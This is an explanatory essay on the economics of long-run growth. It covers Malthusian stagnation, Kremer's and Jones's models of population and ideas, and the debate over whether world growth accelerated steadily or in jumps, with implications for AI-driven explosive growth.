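# What the escape from Malthusian stagnation implies for AI-driven growth explosions

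## What was Malthusian stagnation, and what would a growth explosion be?

For most of human history, technology improved slowly and the population grew with it, but an ordinary person's income stayed about the same. Economists call this Malthusian stagnation, after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English economist and clergyman. He observed in 1798 that when a country grew more food, its people lived better only until population growth used up the gain. England was the first country to escape this pattern, between about 1600 and 1870. The shift to sustained growth in income per person is called the industrial transition, and economists still disagree about its causes.

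Some economists and AI researchers now think another acceleration on that scale is possible. If machines could do most of the work that people do, including the research that improves the machines, world output might grow ten times faster than it does today. They argue this partly from history, since growth has sped up before and the theories that explain why suggest that AI could speed it up again.

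### How a Malthusian economy works

Take an economy that makes everything from labour and land:

Y = A × L^(2/3) × T^(1/3)

Y is the year's total output, measured here as grain, L is the number of workers and T is the area of land. A is the level of technology, or total factor productivity, which determines how much grain a given amount of labour and land yields. The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input, so one percent more workers gives about two-thirds of a percent more grain. Kremer (1993) used a formula of this form in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He called one-third a generous exponent for land, since landlords under sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies had some activity besides farming.

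Income per person is output divided by the number of workers, or A × (T/L)^(1/3). It rises with better technology (A) and with more land per worker (T/L). But land is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase, so each extra worker leaves less land for everyone. *Fruit of the Boom* (2026), a teaching essay from the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, gives an example in which the first worker on an acre grows one unit, the second adds half a unit and the third adds a quarter.

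The other half of the mechanism is births. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) give a version in which each child has a single parent. Parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on children, and each surviving child costs a fixed amount, so richer parents raise more of them. Population holds steady when each parent raises one surviving child, which happens only when income equals the cost of a child divided by the fraction spent on children. If a child costs 25 units of grain and parents spend a quarter of their income on children, that income is 100 units. It doesn't depend on technology, so a society with better ploughs ends up with more farmers but the same income per farmer.

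Now let technology double and follow what happens, with every quantity starting at 1.

| | Technology | Population | Total output | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Population has doubled | 2 | 2 | 3.17 | 1.59 |
| Population has quadrupled | 2 | 4 | 5.04 | 1.26 |
| Population has grown eightfold | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

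When technology doubles, income doubles at once, and population growth then gradually cancels the gain. Income depends on the cube root of land per head, so land per head must fall to an eighth to bring income back to its original level. That takes eight times as many people.

Ashraf and Galor tested whether real economies behaved this way by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used how early each region had taken up farming as a proxy for its technology. Because population might itself have driven technology, they predicted the date of farming from the number of wild plant and animal species fit for domestication that had lived there in prehistory, which no medieval population could have influenced. More advanced places had denser populations, but the estimated effects on income per person were about a tenth the size of those on density and indistinguishable from zero.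 Income figures for the year 1 are crude, though, so failing to detect an effect in them proves little by itself.

The evidence from England is stronger. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) compare wages with population from 1250 onwards. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

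Their estimates also qualify the table. From the change in wages across the Black Death, they infer that a one percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent, whereas the formula above assumes a third of a percent. With 0.7 in place of one-third, population need only grow about 2.7-fold to cancel a doubling of technology. (Ashraf and Galor let technology multiply land instead of the whole harvest, so in their version population need only double.) The direction of the result is therefore more certain than the eightfold figure. Population also adjusted very slowly. A doubling of real incomes added only three to six percentage points per decade to English population growth, and half of a plague's damage to the population remained after more than a century. Wages in a Malthusian economy could therefore stay high for generations.

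### Total output and output per person

In the last row of the table, the economy is eight times larger but nobody is richer. People in this debate conflate growth in total output with growth in output per person. The growth rate of total output is roughly the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of output per person. In Kremer's figures, world population rose from 170 million in the year 1 to 425 million in 1500. If income per person stayed the same, the world economy grew by a factor of 2.5 over those centuries, entirely because there were more people.

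Income per person and total output also have different histories. Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, an essay of November 2026, puts growth in income per person at 0.01 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution and 0.1 percent from about 1750. In the United States it has held steady at 2 percent for the last 150 years. Total world output, over a far longer span, has taken less and less time to double. Halperin asks which of these records should guide expectations, and a person's answer largely determines whether a growth explosion sounds absurd to them. He gives the modern doubling time of total output as about 35 years, which corresponds to 2 percent growth, but world output grows at closer to 3 percent and doubles in about 23 years.

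In a Malthusian economy, extra output fed extra people. Statisticians do not count AI systems as population, so output from additional AI systems would instead appear almost entirely as higher output per person, whoever received the income.

### Rates, doubling times and the shape of growth

Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large differences over time. When growth is slow, the doubling time in years is approximately 70 divided by the percentage rate. This shortcut becomes less accurate at high rates, where the exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), with g as the annual rate expressed as a fraction.

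| Growth per year | Time to double | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | Income per person before the Industrial Revolution |
| 0.1% | 690 years | Income per person from about 1750 |
| 2% | 35 years | Income per person in the United States since the 1870s |
| 3% | 23 years | Total world output in recent times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Common threshold for explosive growth |

The threshold in the last row comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), which defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product (the total output of all countries) above 30 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same number but requires output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent, so that a rebound from a disaster does not qualify. At 3 percent a year, the world economy grows by about a third in a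 decade, while at 30 percent it becomes almost fourteen times as large.

Growth can differ in shape as well as speed. Economists nearly always use "constant growth" to mean growth by the same percentage each year, rather than by the same amount. This is exponential growth, and its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger. One equation covers all of these, dY/dt = k × Y^c, where Y is the size of the economy, dY/dt is the amount added per unit of time, and k is a constant. The economy adds equal amounts each year when c is 0, grows exponentially when c is 1, and grows hyperbolically when c is above 1.

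Suppose c = 2 and the economy starts at size 1 with a growth rate of 1 percent. The rate is 2 percent at size 2 and 4 percent at size 4. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, and the third 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years, so the formula gives an infinite economy at year 100, a date called the singularity. No economy is infinite, so the formula must stop being accurate before then.

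One such date, Friday, 13 November 2026, has already passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of past world population and found that it reached infinity on that day. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. On the hyperbola, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population would have gone from doubling about every 30 years in 1960 to every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Actual population followed it until the 1990s and then fell below.

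The curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates, but it stopped fitting once families began to have fewer children. A more recent fit deserves the same caution. Roodman (2026) fits a model to the long record of world output, and its median year for an explosion is 2047. He draws a more modest lesson, that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

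Growth can be explosive or hyperbolic without being both. An economy growing at a steady 30 percent a year would be growing explosively, but its growth would be exponential. The hyperbola that von Foerster fitted rose, for most of its length, too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice.

### Why growth would accelerate at all

Davidson defines an accumulable input as one that increases when output increases. Machines are accumulable because a society can use part of its output to build more of them. People were also accumulable in a Malthusian economy, because more children survived when there was more grain.

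That alone does not produce acceleration. Doubling the population in the formula above raises output only 1.59-fold, because the amount of land stays the same. Each round of growth supports a smaller one, and the process dies out. Ideas are different because they are nonrival, a property that the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory in 1990. Every factory can use the same solar panel design at once, whereas a worker or a machine can be in only one place. Twice as many farmers need twice as many ploughs, but nobody has to invent the plough again. If technology doubles along with the population, output rises 3.17-fold, even though the amount of land is fixed.

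Economists call this increasing returns to accumulable inputs: doubling every input the economy can produce more of, including ideas, more than doubles output. The larger output then supports a still larger increase in the inputs, and growth is hyperbolic. This requires technology to double along with the other inputs, but new ideas may get harder to find. If the difficulty rises steeply enough, growth will not accelerate.

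Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history according to which input was scarce. Under Malthusian conditions, land was scarce and people were reproducible. In the industrial age, machines became the reproducible input and human labour became scarce, which is why wages rose so much. If AI and robots could do any job, labour would become reproducible again, this time through manufacturing, and Korinek concludes that no fixed factor would remain to limit output. However, his simple model leaves out land and energy, which Erdil and Besiroglu both count among the possible bottlenecks.

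### The argument and what would test it

Davidson gives the fullest version of the historical argument. Growth accelerated, especially during the industrial transition. In the models that explain this, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. This feedback loop broke around 1880 because families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI systems that could replace workers and researchers would restore the loop, since output can buy more AI systems.

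Hardly anyone disputes that growth accelerated, but researchers disagree about how. A feedback loop would produce a growth rate that rose gradually over thousands of years. Long periods of constant growth with a sudden jump between them would suggest a different cause, perhaps a switch from farming to methods that needed little land. Davidson reports that most papers on very long-run growth favour a single structural change of this kind, and that the ancient data are too uncertain to settle the question. If growth did rise in jumps, another jump would still be possible, but we would lose the reason for expecting AI in particular to cause it.

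If people were the source of ideas, then among societies with no contact, the more populous should have advanced faster. If productivity took off where it did because of English law, coal or attitudes to science, while larger populations elsewhere stagnated, that would count against the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to institutional explanations, so they are less sure that multiplying the workforce with AI would be enough to cause a growth explosion.

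Growth stopped accelerating at about the time that births stopped rising with income, which is weak evidence for the theory. Growth might have levelled off for some other reason, and if that reason still holds, a supply of artificial workers would not restart the acceleration.

AI can complete the feedback loop only if it does nearly all the tasks that people now do, including research, and does them cheaply enough for each round of output to buy a larger round of AI. Faster research in places that have automated much of it would be evidence that AI can do this. Evidence against it would be tasks so hard to automate or replace that they limit everything else, and shortages of things that investment cannot quickly supply. After weighing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Economic forecasters in a survey that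 Davidson cites were far more sceptical. They all thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average under 5 percent a year to the end of the century, though the survey gave them growth data only from 1900 onwards and did not mention the possibility of advanced AI.

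## How can population and ideas feed each other until growth accelerates?

Economists usually take the loop between population and ideas from Kremer's 1993 model. It combines Malthusian population growth with one assumption about where inventions come from, and these two are enough to make growth accelerate.

### Kremer's loop

If everyone works in the same farming economy of labour and land, L is the whole population. With the fixed area of land set to 1, income per person is A / L^(1/3). Setting this equal to y, the income at which population holds steady, gives L = (A / y)^3. Each level of technology therefore supports one population size, and a 1 percent improvement supports about 3 percent more people. To keep the algebra short, Kremer assumes that population reaches its new size at once.

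He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and because ideas are nonrival, everybody can use all of them. (A footnote enlists Ted Baxter, a character in an American sitcom, who planned to have six children so that one of them might solve overpopulation.) If each invention also raises productivity by the same percentage, then:

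growth rate of technology = g × L

Here g is research productivity per person. Population grows three times as fast as technology, so:

growth rate of population = 3g × L

The percentage growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, which makes growth hyperbolic. If population L starts at 1 and initially grows at 1 percent a year, then L = 1 / (1 − 0.01t), where t is the year. The first three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years. Each takes half as long as the last because the reciprocal, 1/L, falls by 0.01 every year. It reaches zero in year 100, when L would be infinite.

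| Year | Population in Kremer's loop | Its growth rate | Population growing at a steady 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.1 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 2.7 |

Halfway to the singularity, the two populations still differ by only about a fifth. Real population estimates are much rougher than that. Those that Kremer reprints for the year 1 range from 133 million to 300 million, so nobody could use a few ancient figures to tell the two curves apart. The recent record is clearer. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots the reciprocal of world population, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic, and finds such a line from soon after 1700 until 2000, on course to reach zero in 2030.

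Research productivity, g, affects the date of the singularity but not the shape of the curve. If people were half as inventive, the singularity in the table would come in year 200 instead of year 100. In this model, bad schools or insecure property could delay the acceleration for a very long time but could not prevent it.

In Kremer's model, techniques spread between societies, even if slowly, so the model does not imply that big countries grow faster than small ones. His example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use technology invented by at least as many. A fair test needs societies that could not learn from each other, so Kremer looked at regions that rising seas had cut off at the end of the ice age.

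The economist Ester Boserup had offered another explanation in 1965 for why larger populations might have better technology. She argued that necessity drives people to adopt new methods when the population grows too large for the old ones to feed. Ronald Lee used this idea in 1988 to build a model in which population growth also accelerates. Kremer objects that if necessity were the cause, people should have put less effort into invention as they became richer, but for most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

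A more awkward objection is that poor people may invent less. Kremer concedes that some poor and populous countries, such as India and China, had low research productivity. Adding people to the same land makes each person poorer, so it might reduce the total number of inventions. But if land has an exponent of one-third in the production function, doubling the population lowers income per person by only about 21 percent. Total invention would fall only if that loss more than halved each person's chance of inventing something.

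In a Malthusian economy, population grows when technology improves. Each generation is larger than the last but no poorer, so each person is as likely to invent something as before.

### How incomes escape

In this simple version of the model, population grows towards infinity while everyone's income stays at y. Incomes rise above y only when Kremer drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly.

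To keep income constant, population must grow three times as fast as technology. Technology improves slowly at first. If it improves by 0.01 percent a year, population needs to grow by only 0.03 percent, and an income very slightly above y is enough for that. But a larger population invents faster, so population must then grow faster to keep up, and it does so only if income is higher. Income per person therefore rises slowly long before anything resembling an industrial revolution.

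Eventually population can't grow fast enough to offset technological progress. The highest growth rate in Kremer's world figures is 2 percent a year, in the 1960s. Population growth at that rate offsets technological progress of about 0.67 percent a year, so any faster progress must raise incomes. In England, population may have fallen behind technology much sooner. By Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates, population there responded so slowly to income that technology had to improve by only 0.2 to 0.4 percent a year to hold incomes at twice the Malthusian level.

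Higher incomes also change how many children people have. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including that parents' time is worth more when wages are high and that richer societies invest more in education. He therefore assumes that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones. An economy that gets rich enough goes through the demographic transition, in which death rates fall, then birth rates fall, and higher income no longer means faster population growth. The singularity never arrives because people become rich and have smaller families, even without famine or a shortage of space.

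Kremer shows that income eventually rises in this fuller model wherever the economy starts, provided that population strengthens research by more than land holds it back. He calls this a weak condition.

### The race between ideas and land

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, questioned the assumption that each invention raises productivity by a fixed percentage in a 1992 paper that Kremer discusses. He called it arbitrary and pointed out that it did not fit the decades after the Second World War. World population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, so under that assumption productivity growth should have more than doubled too, but it was constant or falling.

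Jones (2001), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, used a more flexible model, in which some people produce goods and others produce ideas:

output = A^σ × workers^β × land^(1 − β)

new ideas = δ × researchers^λ × A^φ

In the goods equation, A is the stock of ideas, σ determines how strongly ideas raise output, and β determines how strongly workers do. Jones sets σ at 1 and β at two-thirds, which gives the farming economy described above.

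In the ideas equation, the constant δ sets the general pace of discovery. The exponent λ allows for duplication, since two people who separately invent the same plough have produced only one idea. At Jones's value of 0.75, twice as many researchers produce 1.68 times as many ideas. The exponent φ sets how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. When φ is 1, a given number of researchers can raise technology by the same percentage every year, as in Kremer's simple loop. At Jones's value of 0.5, existing ideas help researchers, but the percentage growth rate still falls unless the number of researchers keeps growing. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model.

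Births and deaths depend on income. Better technology lets more people survive while incomes are low, and families have fewer children once incomes are high.

The model can produce an escape from stagnation if a quantity that Jones calls θ (theta) is positive:

θ = λσ / (1 − φ) − (1 − β)

The first term measures what extra people contribute through ideas, and the second measures the loss from crowding the land. With Jones's values, the first term is 0.75 / 0.5, or 1.5, and the second is one-third, so θ is about 1.17.

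For a Malthusian population to double at the same income, technology must become 1.26 times as good. If the same fraction of people do research, there are then twice as many researchers, who produce 1.68 times as many ideas after allowing for duplicated work. Having better technology to build on raises their output by a further 12 percent, to 1.89 times the original number of ideas. Those ideas improve a technology that is already 1.26 times as advanced, so its percentage growth rate is 1.5 times what it was before.

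The growth rate therefore rises by half each time the population doubles, whereas in Kremer's simple loop it doubles. Growth is still hyperbolic. If population starts by growing at 1 percent a year, the first three doublings take about 57, 38 and 25 years, and the singularity comes after about 171 years instead of 100. If θ were zero, every doubling would take equally long. If θ were negative, population and technology would keep growing, but each doubling would take longer than the last, and the economy would never escape Malthusian stagnation.

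θ still matters after an economy has escaped. Kremer works out what happens once population grows at a constant rate that no longer depends on income. In the long run, income per person then grows at θ times the growth rate of population. With Jones's values, 1 percent population growth eventually supports income growth of about 1.17 percent a year. If population stops growing, income per person cannot keep growing at a constant percentage rate unless a rising fraction of people do research.

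The equations also allow for a history in which population plays no part in invention. If λ is zero and φ is about 4, existing ideas lead to new ones however few people there are. Population growth would then have accelerated as in Kremer's loop, but only because technology was speeding up by itself. Kremer rules this out with modern evidence. Technology roughly doubled after the war, and with φ at 4 its growth rate would have risen eightfold. He admits that φ might have been about 4 for most of history and dropped recently, but sees no good reason for such a drop, especially now that science is more systematic.

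### What Jones's simulation gets right and wrong

To see whether the loop could produce something like the actual past, Jones simulated it in 25-year steps, using Kremer's population figures, which go back to 25,000 BC. In one version he held constant the innovation share, the fraction of the economy's output that goes to inventors. That version includes no discovery of coal, patent reform or change in attitudes toward science.

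Living standards still barely move for thousands of years and then rise steeply, which Jones attributes to a virtuous circle between people and ideas. The result shows that a long stagnation followed by a takeoff doesn't need a special event to set it off, but it doesn't rule one out. In Jones's full simulation, the most important factor in the transition was a rise in the innovation share.

With the share held constant, the simulated population also grows far too large, eventually stabilising at more than 400 billion. Gibbs notes that the actual population has only recently passed 8 billion. Across all the land in Kremer's figures, including deserts, 400 billion people would average about 3,000 per square kilometre.

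The error is less absurd than it looks, because 400 billion is fewer than six doublings from 8 billion. Births in the simulation exceed deaths for too long, or by too much, before rising incomes bring them into balance. This barely affects the explanation of ancient stagnation, when families were far below those incomes. The modern part of the simulation is less reliable because, with a constant innovation share, overestimating the population also overestimates the number of researchers and the ideas they produce.

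### Why nonrivalry is not enough

Although ideas are nonrival, a growing population that shares all of them perfectly may still never escape poverty. People and ideas alone have to make up for the fixed amount of land, and they can fail to do so.

Suppose that φ is −2 instead of 0.5, meaning that new discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up, and keep Jones's other values. The first term of θ falls to 0.25, less than the one-third subtracted for land. Each doubling of the population then reduces its growth rate by about 16 percent, and people stay poor even though they keep inventing things forever.

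The outcome depends on numbers that economists do not know well. Erdil and Besiroglu use a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on US productivity, that puts the contribution of ideas at only 0.32, while Kremer's figures imply 2. The loss from land is also uncertain. Kremer puts land's share as low as one-tenth in a version of his model that includes capital, such as buildings and machines, which an economy can accumulate as it grows. Wages after the Black Death, which Bouscasse and colleagues studied, suggest a loss of about 0.7.

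| Contribution of ideas | Loss from land | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kremer) | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 (Jones) | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| 1.5 (Jones) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.32 (modern US) | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.32 (modern US) | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| 0.32 (modern US) | 0.7 | −0.38 |

With the American estimate and Jones's own exponent for land, the condition fails by about a hundredth. Population would then grow almost exactly exponentially, with its growth rate falling too slowly to notice. The condition is weak, as Kremer calls it, only if research responds to population much more strongly than it seems to have in the modern United States.

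The loop may still have worked in the past. The American figure comes from a rich country in an age of organised research, and nobody has measured how quickly ideas became harder to find in the year 1000. Ploughs and crop rotations may have been much easier to improve than computer chips are. There were also few full-time researchers then, and many improvements must have come from people doing their ordinary work, so the modern exponents may not describe the same activity.

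Kremer's larger figure is not an independent measurement either. He derives it by assuming that population growth was proportional to population during the Malthusian era and that, in modern times, technology has grown at 2 percent a year and population at 1 percent. Only λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4 fit both assumptions. Because he used the historical acceleration to find θ, he cannot use θ to explain why the acceleration had to happen. If technology did come from people, the acceleration is good evidence that θ was positive, but the value of θ will not persuade someone who doubts that technology came from people.

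A positive θ doesn't guarantee accelerating growth, because Kremer's model leaves out exhaustible resources, any upper limit to technology, and the possibility that people forget how to do things. He notes that if people did forget, a small enough population might lose techniques as fast as it invented them, and stagnate or die out, though he thinks this matters for a few isolated places, not for the world as a whole.

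## Did world growth accelerate steadily or in separate jumps?

Kremer's loop implies that growth accelerated gradually over thousands of years. In the rival account, farming and later industry each ended a long era of slow growth. Both accounts include a sharp rise after about 1700. They differ most over the thousands of years before that, for which the figures are worst.

### Where the ancient figures come from

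Most long-run studies take their early populations from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, a working paper on economists' use of the atlas, calls its figures before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. Scholars have some evidence for such figures, including censuses from ancient China and Rome and estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Other totals provide little independent support because, as Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. In a shorter account for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he quotes McEvedy and Jones's joking admission that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

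Population estimates for dates before 10,000 BC rest on even less evidence. The ecologist Edward Deevey estimated that one million people were alive in 300,000 BC by multiplying an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres by a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre. A later estimate gave half a million for a still earlier period, but when Roodman multiplied the area and density behind that estimate, he got nearly ten million.

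Researchers estimate ancient output by multiplying population by a guess at income per person. Roodman starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BC and assumes an income of $400 each per year in 1990 dollars, a standard figure for bare subsistence, for a world economy of $1.6 billion. From the year 1, he uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of average income. Between Maddison's early dates, Roodman assumes income rose and fell with population. His estimate of average income therefore falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although English wages rose after the Black Death.

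Brad De Long, who built the first million-year series of world output, instead measured how income and population growth moved together from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, and assumed that the same relationship had held since the Stone Age. He estimated that incomes rose by about a fifth in the first thousand years AD, whereas Maddison later estimated that they fell slightly.

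A graph of ancient output is therefore mostly a graph of ancient population, so fitting both does not count as two separate tests of a model. A small change to a single population estimate can also reverse the result. The table shows the growth implied by Kremer's range of population estimates for the year 1, assuming 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500.

| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
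|---|---|---|
| 133 million | 0.035% | 0.077% |
| 170 million (Kremer's choice) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

With the lowest estimate, growth more than doubled after the year 1. With the highest, it fell by almost half.

### Hanson's series of eras

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998; figures here are from the May 2000 revision) treats the world economy as the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. Total growth can still speed up, because the faster-growing economies become a larger share of the total. Suppose an old economy of size 100 doubles every 900 years, and a new one of size 1 doubles every 15 years. At first, the total grows by about 0.12 percent a year. After a century, the two are about the same size and the total grows by about 2.4 percent a year. After another century, it grows by nearly 5 percent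 a year.

He fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output, starting two million years ago. Three eras added together fitted badly because the change from farming to industry was too gradual, so he added a fourth, which doubled every 58 years and matched no obvious way of life. He preferred a different solution, which kept three eras but changed how they combined:

total = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

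When a is 1, this is simple addition. The switch from old to new is more sudden when a is larger and very slow when a is near zero. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggests the values differ because farmers competed with hunters for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

| Era | Doubling time, four eras added | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred version |
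|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions had an average error of under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But they were also more flexible, because each has eight fitted parameters and a hyperbola has at most three.

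In Hanson's preferred version, the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. A similar speed-up in the next era would make the world economy double about every one to two weeks. Hanson dated the change in several ways. If each era lasts about as many doublings of output as the one before, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other rules gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120, some by counting the evolution of larger animal brains as an earlier era. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model* (Overcoming Bias), he expected the change within a century or so and a doubling time of a month or less. He also conceded that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

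Two or three past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson's own checks show that the transition dates are the weakest part. When fitted only to data up to 1900, his preferred version would have predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, compared with the actual 37-fold. That fit got the industrial doubling time almost right but put the transition 40 years later than the fit to the full data did.

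In the preferred version of the separate-eras model, the industrial economy overtakes the older one in 2020, when total growth should be midway between their two rates, at nearly 6 percent a year. By Open Philanthropy's figures, world output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. The recent slowdown therefore counts against this model too.

### Roodman's alternative histories

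Roodman wanted to know whether one rule, with some luck added, could produce the whole record. His model is:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is world output and dY is its change over a very short time, dt. The first term is the part of output that people reinvest in growth, at a rate set by s. In the second term, δ is a steady percentage gain or loss, such as the loss from machines wearing out. In the last term, dW is a random shock at each moment, and σ sets how large the shocks are.

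Without the shocks and losses, output grows at an annual rate of s × Y^B. This is the earlier equation dY/dt = k × Y^c with B equal to c − 1, so growth is hyperbolic when B is above 0. Each shock changes the level of output from which growth continues, so a bad century can delay all later growth.

Roodman fitted this to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time the economy doubles. Half of the simulated futures that started from the 2019 economy had exploded by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

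Scaling the ancient figures up or down by their estimated margin of error, which is largest for the oldest ones, moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. Other data choices had larger effects. Adding Deevey's estimates for the years before 10,000 BC put B at 0.63 and the median date at 2041. Also using yearly figures after 1950 changed these to 0.52 and 2060. With De Long's income estimates and data ending in 2000, the median date was 2022.

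The simulations also show that chance could shift the timing of explosive growth by thousands of years. Open Philanthropy describes 20 runs that all start from the actual economy of 10,000 BC. Growth explodes by 3000 BC in one run and still hasn't exploded by AD 5000 in some others. So even if growth is hyperbolic, the date of an industrial revolution may be unpredictable.

To test whether the industrial transition could have been chance, Roodman fitted the model to earlier data and simulated later growth. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the simulations for those years took account of earlier growth. If the model were right, such high results would be scattered at random, so three in a row suggest that nineteenth-century growth departed from its earlier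 pattern. Since 1960, output has been low relative to the simulations because growth has not accelerated as predicted.

This makes the 2047 date doubtful. With B at 0.55, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires the economy to be growing by 6 to 7 percent a year already, about twice its actual rate. The model's forecast is based on the size of the economy and doesn't account for its recent slow growth. Under the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is one in 10^69, but that figure leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

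Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He took a related model with several inputs and added natural resources that growth depletes. In that version, output took off and then crashed to zero.

### What the years before 1700 can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that a hyperbola can fit the whole record even if growth jumped only once. An economy that did not grow at all until 1700 and then grew by 2 percent a year would be larger in the fast period than in the slow one, so a regression would show growth rising with size. To tell steady acceleration from a single jump, he looked at what happened before the jump.

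He used the atlas's world populations from 10,000 BC and fitted the rule that population grows at a rate of a × P^b, where P is population and b plays the same role as Roodman's B. With data up to 1700, b was between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes 1, the value in Kremer's simple loop, where the growth rate is proportional to population, but it includes 0, which means exponential growth. b was clearly above zero only when he added data up to about 1750.

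However, the atlas's estimates are unevenly spaced, and when Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, b was above zero for most of the period. This result depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when people were first taking up farming. Without it, b was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book, so he did not think either result proved much.

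Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological studies, which estimate a region's population from the number of charcoal fragments, human remains and other finds dated to each period. Most of the graphs in these studies show a large burst of growth, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. In many regions the population then stayed level or fell. The average growth rate over the few thousand years around a burst was about the same as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500.

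The archaeological finds look more like evidence of separate jumps than of steady acceleration. In a reply to Garfinkel's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that such finds can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel put the chance that they are useless for this question at about one in three. He had also used genetic estimates, but another reader pointed out that these measure effective population size, which can fall while the total population rises, for example when one tribe wipes out another and then expands. Garfinkel agreed that the genetic data probably could not help.

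He concludes that the evidence fits a one-time change at least as well as a long acceleration. This change, which he calls a phase transition, might come from removing a barrier to growth or passing a tipping point. He leans towards this view partly because most economic historians seem to hold it, but he stresses how little anyone knows about growth before modern times.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong number. The growth rate doesn't have to be proportional to size (B = 1) for a singularity to follow. Any B above zero is enough, and a lower B only delays it. If B is 1, the singularity is twice as far away as the next doubling. If B is 0.55, it is about three times as far away, and if B is 0.2, nearly eight times.

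Garfinkel accepted the point. His range for the years before 1700 runs from slightly negative values to just below the value Roodman found for all of history. The early data therefore count against the simplest version of Kremer's model, but we can't tell from them whether growth was accelerating more slowly or not at all.

### How many eras is too many?

If we can't decide from the data, a simpler theory might deserve more trust. Christiano argued that a model with three separate exponentials has too many parameters. Each era has its own growth rate and starting point, so the model would fit fairly well even if history had followed some other pattern. Roodman's equation has only four parameters. Christiano also noted that three exponentials fit very badly after 1500, the period with the most reliable figures, because growth rose over several centuries.

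He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against steady acceleration, since growth in those centuries was slower than a hyperbola would predict. The remaining data show an obvious acceleration over the very long run and another since 1500.

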